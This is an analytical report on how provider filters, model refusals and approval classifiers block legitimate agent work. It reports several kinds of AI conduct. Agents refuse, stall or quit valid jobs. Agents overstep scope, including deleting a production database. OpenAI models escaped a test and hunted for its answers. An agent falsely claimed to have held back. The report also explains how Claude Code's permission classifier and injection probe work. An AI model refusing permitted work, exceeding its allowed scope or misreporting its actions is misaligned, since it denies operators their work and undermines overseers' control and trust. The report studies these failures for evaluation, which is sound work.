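Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how responders tried to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. They wanted the agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the traces that identify the intruder, work out which credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' "safety guardrails" blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit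 code.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually expect. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company.

This was a valid task, since the company was reading its own log to repair its own systems. The alarming material was in the log, not in the responders' request, so the case closely fits the definition of context-induced denial of service. But it is not a matched pair, because GLM-5.2 differs from the hosted models in more than its filters, and Hugging Face does not report giving the hosted models a version of the log without the attack code.

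This result looks very different from that of the student competition in "Defensive Refusal Bias", where models refused none of the log-analysis requests. Those requests were single chat messages sent to models from 2024. Hugging Face sent newer models a large amount of real attack material, which may matter more than what the task is called.

#### Which providers and which layer

Hugging Face's disclosure refers to providers and hosted models in the plural but names no provider. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also refers to frontier models without naming them. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the block to one unnamed model from a leading US company. The newsletter Platformer names OpenAI and Anthropic, but only in a passing remark about why other companies formed an alliance for open-source security tools. Hugging Face does not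 confirm that either company was involved in the blocking.

It is also uncertain which layer stopped the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the providers' guardrails blocked them, which suggests a provider filter. But Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, wrote in an article for the training organisation SANS that "the models refused". People often use "guardrails" for both filters and a model's training, so the word is weak evidence for either. The stop reasons in the rejected replies would show which layer was responsible, but Hugging Face has not published them.

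According to Lee, the attacking agent also left long monologues and pieces of benchmark code in the log. The code looked like rootkits, the hidden programs an intruder uses to keep control of a machine. This leftover material may have made matters worse, because a filter could have reacted partly to it.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get their accounts flagged during an incident. A flagged account would be more serious than a blocked request because it could also affect unrelated work. Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, was speaking generally and did not claim that this had happened to his company.

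#### The attacker had no filter

When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it did not yet know who had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that normally prevent high-risk cyber activity. The models escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

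The attacker was therefore working without a filter layer that paying customers cannot switch off. OpenAI had removed the filters it uses on released models, so the incident does not show those filters failing and is weaker support for abandoning them than it first appears. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### Measured refusals by layer

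BioSecBench-Refusal measures how often the filter stops a task and how often the model does. Wintermute and colleagues gave 107 biology tasks, written by 14 specialists, to agents that could read files and run tools. Sixty-one of the tasks are routine analyses adapted from published research. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a request similar to antivenom work. The other 46 are fictional requests with a concealed hazard. One asks for help producing the protein in an attached file, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by analyzing the file.

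The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. Each combination attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused both kinds of task the most, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

Provider filters caused most of these refusals by stopping the tasks before the agent had reasoned about them. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

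Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model received only the 60% of tasks that the filter let through. It declined 4% of all tasks, which is about 7% of those it received. Nobody knows how it would have handled the blocked tasks. It might have accepted nearly all of them, or the filter might have removed exactly the ones it would have declined. To find out, researchers would have to run the same tasks with the filter off, which usually requires the provider's cooperation.

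About a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result, and Wintermute and colleagues counted these as not blocked. If filters stopped some of them, the true refusal rates are higher.

#### Keywords or the whole subject?

Wintermute and colleagues suspect that the filters react to surface wording. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which is consistent with one trigger causing both kinds of refusal. But a filter that blocked most of biology regardless of wording would produce the same correlation.

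The study's design also partly explains the higher refusal rate for routine tasks. The specialists avoided obvious warning words when writing the hazardous tasks, while the routine tasks contained many terms such as "pathogen". The two groups are also not matched pairs. Wintermute and colleagues add that an ideal agent might refuse some of the routine tasks, because the acceptable level of risk depends on who is using the system.

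In a second version of the test, the agent only had to judge whether it should accept each task. One GPT-5.5 combination turned down 20% of routine tasks by its own judgement, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Across GPT-5.5 and Grok, correct refusals of hazardous tasks rose from 13% to between 14.5% and 19.6%. Wintermute and colleagues see promise in this, and expect safeguards to move from screening words towards reasoning about the biology. For an operator with valid work, the results look poor so far, because asking the agent about risk seems to have added many more refusals of routine work than detections of real hazards. Few runs got past the filters, however, and the estimates are rough.

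#### From biology to servers

The refusal rates should not be applied to infrastructure work, because providers are unusually cautious about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter targets exploitation and other offensive work, so most server maintenance falls outside its intended scope. The benchmark's specialists also chose routine tasks that looked risky, and a certificate renewal looks much less risky.

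The same companies put separate filters around the same models whether the agent is studying a protein or a server, and a single block can end a long task in either field. Attached files may trigger these filters more often in server work, because an intruder's commands appear in a log as plain text, while the hazard in a protein file becomes visible only through analysis and a filter that reads words will miss it.

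Weidener and colleagues gave chat models matched protein-design tasks, which isolate the effect of biological risk better but did not involve agents or servers. A comparable benchmark for servers would need to use the same log with and without attack code, and record which layer stopped each run.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Security researchers complained almost immediately. In Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai's TechCrunch article *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that a request to write secure code counted as cybersecurity work and "you get downgraded". He thought the filter was reacting to keywords. The article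 also quoted a researcher on X who had triggered the safeguards by "even asking for a code review".

These are individual complaints that don't include the prompts or the number of attempts. They also describe a downgrade rather than a complete stop, because flagged requests normally went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic later brought Fable 5 back in July after a suspension, it acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

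One set of agent results gives an idea of what a downgrade costs. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. When the safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

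of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5.2-point difference is not a clean measure of the filter's effect. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% when it attempted the whole test, so its result on the diverted tasks was about what one would expect from the weaker model.

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes asking two coding agents for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had released with a colleague. Neither Claude Code with Fable 5 nor Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol completed the review. One stopped early, and the other proposed continuing with a less capable model. Codex mapped the possible routes of attack and then refused to go further. Ng's team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

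A screenshot shows that Fable 5's safeguards flagged the scan, so a provider filter acted in that case. Ng does not say whether the model or a filter stopped Codex. Either could have reacted when the work turned from mapping attacks to finding flaws.

Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help a team examine its own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have sent the same files with the same request. Ng also has a stake in the comparison, because his team used OpenWorker itself to finish the job.

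### The OpenCode attack

Three months after the Hugging Face incident, responders at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding tool, met a similar obstacle. According to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026), an attacker got into one of the company's old systems in October and obtained access keys belonging to 1.4% of the users of its paid service. Dax Raad, a co-founder, reported 48 hours of continuous attacks, during which the company kept its defensive agents running.

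Raad wrote on X that the AI models his team used to analyse the malicious code refused to process it because it triggered their safety filters. *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of an Axios report, adds that the models helped at first but began refusing when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later got access to less restricted models through OpenAI's programme for verified defenders.

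The sequence suggests that the material triggered the refusals, since the files changed while the team and its purpose stayed the same. But the requests probably changed too, from general questions about the incident to analysis of particular code. Neither news report names the models that refused or quotes a blocked request. Both rely on Raad's posts for this part of the story, so the account is first-hand and credible but not independently checked.

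### Why providers keep strict filters

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that AI companies have been reluctant to relax their safeguards because attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that the work was legitimate and defensive. The exposed criminal records that Cisco Talos studied show the same tactic.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic gives two further reasons for filtering broadly. The same question can help a security professional or a criminal, and criminals with money at stake will work hard to get around a filter. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and it explains in the later post on biology that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It therefore blocked some requests that were very likely harmless and planned to block fewer of them later. By August it had rewritten the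 classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own tests.

Government pressure also contributed. Forlini reports that the Trump administration used export controls in June to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own cyber safeguards. A provider under this pressure has more to lose from letting through one harmful request, which can get its whole product blocked, than from annoying a customer by blocking a valid one.

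In the threshold rule, *B* is the harm done by blocking a valid task. The provider bears little of that harm, and the filter can't detect when it is large. For example, Hugging Face's requests during an intrusion had to pass the same filter as a hobbyist's.

#### What the published rates mean

Anthropic stated at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions where the filter was right to block a request, so it is not a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. It is also an average over all users. If one session in fifty involved security work, the filter could interrupt every one of those sessions and still trigger in only 2% of all sessions.

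A false-alarm rate per session also differs from a rate per request, because an agent may send dozens of requests in one job, each with the accumulated history. If each request has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a job of 30 requests has a 26% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a log excerpt that triggers the filter once will probably do so again.

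Neither Anthropic's launch post nor OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident gives a false-positive rate for cybersecurity requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes Anthropic as expecting that the July safeguards would not block all low-risk routine defence, which could mean they block very little of it or most of it.

### The approval layer

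The layer closest to the operator has the most detailed published figures. Claude Code used to ask a person by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Its auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives most of these decisions to a classifier. It is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

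Fixed rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. The classifier's quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, a second stage examines the same material with written reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools return. The agent therefore can't get a bad command approved by justifying it, and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. In the certificate job, the break-in entries in the log would not affect the classifier's decision, but a ministry's hostname could if it appears in the command.

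The same design also keeps useful evidence from the classifier. Suppose the approved ticket calls for restarting all four load balancers, but the engineer has typed only "sort out the certificates". The classifier never receives the ticket, because the agent reads it through a tool. Anthropic's default rules block production deployments and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create, and anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier might well deny the restarts. The engineer could prevent this by naming the restarts in the instruction, or by listing the machines as trusted and adding an exception.

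A separate probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious. A log full of an intruder's commands might trigger it. The probe would not block anything, but its warning would add to the alarming text in the model's context.

#### How often it blocks harmless actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

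An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found many more false alarms. It used four types of task, including restarting a service, and made the requests deliberately ambiguous: the user's intention was clear, but the exact target or the possible damage was not. The system blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%), according to the summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. A language model labelled the actions, and people did some checks.

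Applied to the certificate job, the two rates lead to very different expectations. If each of the job's nine orders, installations and restarts carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one wrongful denial is

1 − 0.996⁹ ≈ 4% at Anthropic's rate, and 1 − 0.802⁹ ≈ 86% at the rate for ambiguous requests.

A clearly worded job should be nearer the lower figure. But Anthropic's employees were mostly using a coding tool for their own work, and restarting a client's production machines is riskier. Anthropic warns that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

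In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic reports that about 10% of one customer team's sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not hold up legitimate work. The figure does not show how many denials were correct. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would include a denial even if every action were harmless.

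One denial does not normally end the task. The agent is told the reason and instructed to look for a safer way, and Anthropic reports that it usually finds one. Some steps have no alternative, such as restarting a load balancer that needs a restart. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running unattended and cannot ask, it ends the process.

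## Warnings, confirmations and stalls

Even when nothing blocks the certificate job outright, the agent can miss the deadline by repeatedly warning, asking for needless approvals or quitting partway.

### How small interruptions add up

Suppose a job has 50 steps and each step has an independent 2% chance of stopping the run. The share of runs that finish is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

More than half of the runs stop by step 35. For 90% to finish, the operator would have to cut the risk of stopping to about 0.2% per step. The certificate job has only nine steps, so at 2% per step about 83% of runs would finish. An agent that does well on short jobs can therefore fail most long ones.

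Real risks are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that one client in ten has a context that stops the agent at 20% of steps, and the other nine cause no trouble. The average risk at the first step is still 2%, but 90% of runs now finish, and the tenth client gets almost nothing done. An operator who looks only at the overall completion rate would miss this. An earlier refusal in the history can also raise the risk at later steps of the same run.

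Approvals use up time even when the answer is always yes. If the agent asks for six approvals one at a time and each takes 20 minutes, the waiting alone takes two hours and the 90-minute window closes. If the work needs 30 minutes, the window has room for only three waits. If the agent asked for all six approvals in one message, it would wait 20 minutes in total.

### Act, ask or refuse

The threshold rule from the first section mainly compares acting with refusing. Suppose the invented penalties are the same, 1 for blocking a valid task and 50 for carrying out a harmful one. Suppose also that the probability of harm is 1% and that asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 for delay and interruption.

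| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |
| Ask, and someone answers reliably | 0.1 |
| Ask, and nobody answers | 0.99, plus up to 0.1 for the question |

An unanswered question therefore costs about as much as a refusal. Most cases fall between the last two rows. Let *q* be the chance that someone answers in time. If the agent does nothing without an answer, asking has an expected cost of

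0.1 + 0.99(1 − *q*).

Asking has a lower expected loss than acting only if *q* is above about 60%. So if the engineer on call answers only half of the messages sent at two in the morning, the agent would do better to act without asking. At a 10% probability of harm, asking is better even if nobody answers, because the expected loss from acting is then 5.

Asking also helps only if the approver catches enough of the harmful tasks. If the approver catches a share *r* of them, the expected loss from asking is 0.1 + 0.5(1 − *r*), which is lower than the loss from acting only if *r* is above 20%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but people who approve prompts that often may well stop reading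 them.

Asking repeatedly about the same doubt soon cancels the benefit of asking. Five questions carry a total penalty of 0.5, the same as acting without asking, and six carry 0.6. Another question is worthwhile only if it settles something the earlier answers left open.

### Measuring unnecessary questions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents with tools ask for help. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, code repair and general tool use, and removed information such as a file name or a deadline from the instructions. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to find out whether the missing information mattered. This produced 285 incomplete tasks. A language model played the user and answered questions about what was missing.

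Another model judged the runs in which the agent asked something. It could mark a run as over-clarification for three reasons:

- **Redundant questions:** the agent repeated a question or asked for information it already had from the user.
- **Unnecessary questions:** the answer was already in the task.
- **Excessive cost:** the agent asked at least three questions, and they improved its performance too little to justify the number.

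In runs where the agent asked questions, the judge found over-clarification in 38% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 8% to 12% for two Gemini models. It found that agents asked too little in 21% to 31% of these runs, depending on the model, and this was the more common fault for every model except GPT-5.2. These figures leave out runs in which the agent asked nothing, so they probably understate how often agents ask too little.

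Pu and colleagues also divided each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. On the general tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 42% to 74%. Opus 4.5 asked about 210 and rose from 47% to 78%, so GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for almost the same gain. Asking often was still useful on code repair, where GPT-5.2's questions raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing.

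A short note about the user also changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 266 when the system prompt described the user as sitting with it and waiting to answer, but only 124 when the prompt described a busy user to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The extra 142 questions raised its average partial-progress score by 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124. A hosting company could use a similar note to tell its agent who is on shift, though the agent would then miss some useful answers.

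The judge also counts it as a fault when an agent bundles several questions, because the user may not answer them all. This rule suits an attentive user better than a slow one. If an approver takes 20 minutes to reply, bundling the six approvals would save 100 minutes.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studthe behavior of chat models with a benchmark called RegretBench. Each request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers. It earns one point for identifying the right meaning and loses points for unhelpful questions and for the amount of text it generates.

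Regret is the number of points a model loses compared with a reference strategy that plans its questions using a list of the possible meanings. To make different requests comparable, the benchmark divides this by the most that asking could have gained:

normalised regret = (reference score − model's score) / (reference score − score for answering immediately).

A value of 0 means that the model did as well as the reference strategy. At 1 it did no better than answering immediately, and above 1 it did worse. These are four of the results on general-knowledge questions:

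| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and usually got the meaning wrong. K2-Think V2 got the meaning right much more often but had by far the highest regret. It took about three times as many turns as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its penalty for generated text was 33 times as high, so most of its regret comes from long output rather than needless questions.

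Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 2.3 turns when the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, up from 1.1, and still found the right meaning less often. An approver who sends unclear answers could cause similar delays.

Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. A wrong answer in their test loses only one point, so the scores are a poor guide to production servers, where one mistake can do far more harm than a long conversation.

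Both benchmarks vary how much information is missing but not how sensitive the context is, so neither can show whether a ministry's name would make an agent ask more questions about a fully specified job. LHAW's flag for unnecessary questions could help test this. An experimenter would put every detail in the ticket, run the job for both the retailer and the ministry, and compare how often the flag appears.

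### Agents that should have asked

Too little caution can do far more damage than a missed window. Ji and colleagues describe the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent given a task in a staging environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

Their own study shows that agents often guess when an instruction is unclear. They tested coding agents on 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting an old branch, rolling back a release or restarting a deployment. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, all with the same environment and correct action. The versions differed in how clearly they described the action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared or production systems.

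The agents worked without human approval, in isolated containers that simulated some of the larger services. A script checked what they had changed, and a language model classified the runs in which they had not acted. The results, as percentages of all runs, were:

| Software and model | Correct action only | Wrong target or too broad | Asked | Refused | Stopped without acting or asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
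| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the higher range as a share of all runs.

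Unclear targets hurt performance most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest description, only 8.6% were, yet the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs. In deployment and traffic control, the area closest to restarting a load balancer, they exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8% of runs. Asking which machine to restart would therefore often be worth the delay. The certificate job already names all four load balancers, so the agent has less to ask about.

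The software around the model affected whether it asked the operator a question or stalled. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it was more likely to stop after an analysis or a trial run that changed nothing. It overstepped about equally often in both. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex software makes it easier for the model to ask the user, though they did not test this separately.

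Higher stakes made little difference. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it could affect shared or production systems. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. This is some evidence that high stakes alone don't stop an agent from acting, although the stakes appeared in the instruction rather than in the surrounding context.

Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 may have asked questions slightly less often in the contained versions (42.0%) than in the others (47.1%). Ji and colleagues call this flat, but with about 1,100 runs of each type, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points if the runs were independent. The study does not measure needless questions separately, because its rates for exactly named targets also include instructions that described the action vaguely.

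In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured failures to act as well as failures to stop. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for agents with simulated tools. One version of each task was safe to carry out, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records.

On average, the 17 models handled 80.6% of the safe versions correctly but only 59.1% of the versions where they should have stopped. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The agents were no better at stopping when a task would change something than when it only involved getting information.

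To pass a version that called for stopping, the agent had to refuse or ask for clarification. In 17.8% of these runs it took no harmful action but never told the user it was holding back, which the operator would experience as a stall. In 19.7% it went ahead, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back.

Agents that gave warnings did not always act carefully. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool result had already revealed it to the agent.

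The agents failed 19.4% of the safe versions of the tasks on average. This is an upper limit on needless caution, because it includes ordinary errors as well as unnecessary refusals and questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). At the other extreme, Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly in 91.7% of the safe versions and stopped correctly in 43.6% of the others.

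Switching from Gemini 3 Flash to Opus 4.7 would therefore lose about 15 of every 100 safe tasks and correctly stop about 35 more of every 100 unsafe ones. If each failure to stop is 50 times as bad as losing a safe task, the switch is worthwhile when more than about 0.9% of tasks are unsafe. But the average failure may be less serious than that, because half of the tasks in AgentAbstain only ask for information, and a silent halt counts as a failure even though it does no damage. If the average failure is only 5 times as bad as losing a safe task, the switch is worthwhile only when more than about 8% of tasks are unsafe.

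### Jobs that stop partway

Users have reported coding agents that start a job and then decline to finish it. The case that most clearly involves caution comes from a developer who used Claude Managed Agents to write code. According to the developer's Hacker News post, *Regression*, every file the agent read came with an instruction to check for malware. The agent spent time and tokens on the check and confirmed that the code was harmless. It then took the instruction as a ban on writing or changing code, and quit. The developer still had to pay for those sessions.

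This is one person's account, but it closely fits the definition of context-induced denial of service. The task was valid, and the text that stopped it arrived with the files. The agent had already determined whether the code was dangerous. The reminder came with every file, so the agent had a new chance to misread it each time, as with the repeated risk in the 50-step job.

Other jobs have stopped without any sign of a safety concern. In *Agents executing a plan say they will do something then don't*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that plans of about 20 steps broke down around step 5. The agent kept saying it would continue and then ended its turn. Eventually it claimed it could not carry out the whole plan in one turn. Cursor attributed this to a prompting problem that left the agent in "a reasoning loop" and recommended splitting the plan into groups of five to seven steps.

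In another Cursor thread, *AI refuses to complete a plan and just says "No". Uhm..?*, the agent built about a fifth of a plan and declared it finished. When the user asked for the rest, it answered "No". The reply suggested that the agent had decided the task was done, and that long sessions can make it lose track.

The blog post *When Your Codex Agent Says No* (2026) summarises a similar complaint about OpenAI's Codex, which reportedly planned several stages and then declined later ones because of their "total scope". The post treats this as a safety refusal but includes no record of the run, and "total scope" could just as easily refer to the amount of work.

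All of these failures look like an unfinished job to the operator, so counting abandoned plans would overstate the effect of caution unless each plan was also run for a neutral client as a comparison.

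## Ways to reduce needless blocking

A remedy helps only if it applies to the layer that stopped the task. For example, approval for security work can relax a provider's filter, but it won't help an agent that waits all night for someone to confirm a restart.

### Checking identity outside the conversation

Because anyone can claim to have permission in a prompt, Anthropic and OpenAI also check who a customer is before the work starts, and relax their cybersecurity safeguards for approved accounts. An attacker could still steal an approved account or lie in an application, but both are harder than making a false claim in a prompt.

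Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
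| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and attest that they use controls such as multi-factor authentication. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent.

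Specialized Access partly addresses the objection to the always-refuse rule for critical systems, because a power company's own testers can qualify for it. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

The hosting company shouldn't need the programme to renew certificates, since Anthropic intends it for work that the ordinary safeguards block. Investigating last month's break-in would fall under Defense Access. But the investigation is for a client, so the company would also need a separate approval for external use, which takes about another week. The target times for the two approvals total roughly nine days, so the company has to apply long before an incident. Anthropic also requires staff to review what the client receives, which may rule out an agent that changes a client's servers unattended overnight.

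An applicant's clients can also affect its application. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. That description might fit a defence contractor, but not a hosting company with one ministry among many clients. The contractor can at least present evidence to a reviewer, which it can't do when a filter blocks a command.

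OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its set of security products. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. A team with only Blue access could see more refusals after upgrading to a GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI also bars customers from using Daybreak in customer-facing workflows and refers companies that want this to a partner programme.

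After approval, an administrator still has to turn the access on. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user must also turn on a setting that is off by default. In Anthropic's developer console, a company that exceeds its user limit for either of the two higher tiers loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. One administrator who adds too many colleagues could therefore interrupt the whole team's work.

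#### How much the filter contributes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test that helps separate the effect of the provider's filter from that of the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests under the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filter. The model therefore refused or failed to answer 98% of the requests even without the filter. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered 95.0%.

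These requests involved work such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits together. One asked for a tool that a thief would also want, which gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. The filter could matter much more for reading a log or patching a server. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, and it counted answers rather than completed agent tasks. The test also had no separate group of requests that the model should refuse even from a verified user, so the 95.0% shows that GPT-5.6-Cyber is willing to answer but not whether it can tell which requests to refuse.

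Verified users have complained that the same request could get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, a Ukrainian news report from July 2026. The report includes no prompts or refusal rates and predates both companies' current tiers. Random variation in a model's replies could also produce this pattern.

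Both companies acknowledge that approved users will still be blocked sometimes. Neither company states on its programme page how often this happens in routine defensive work, so an operator can't tell in advance how much applying would help.

### Judging the work instead of the topic

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, explains how the content-based framework by Linder and colleagues would work in practice. The UK AI Security Institute funded part of the research. The main example is two prompts that both ask a model to search a cloud account for credentials, extract the secrets and delete the audit logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other because the stated purposes differed.

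Irregular's experts ignored the stated purpose and rated the request on five criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive contribution | How much of an attack a full answer would carry out | Meaningful, since it includes core steps of the theft |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
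| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve the user's defences | Limited |
| Legitimate frequency | How often honest users would ask for this | Low |

A provider then turns the ratings into a rule. In one strict example, the model may help only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The cloud request meets neither condition, so the model would refuse it whatever reason the user gave. Here the framework stops the model from helping with a harmful request rather than from refusing a valid one.

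The strict rule could easily stop the certificate job. Restarting a load balancer contributes almost nothing to an attack, but it also has little defensive benefit on its own, so it would fail the rule. Irregular acknowledges that a rule this strict would block many legitimate requests. A better rule for server work would allow any action that contributes little to an attack and carries low risk, and consider defensive benefit only for other actions.

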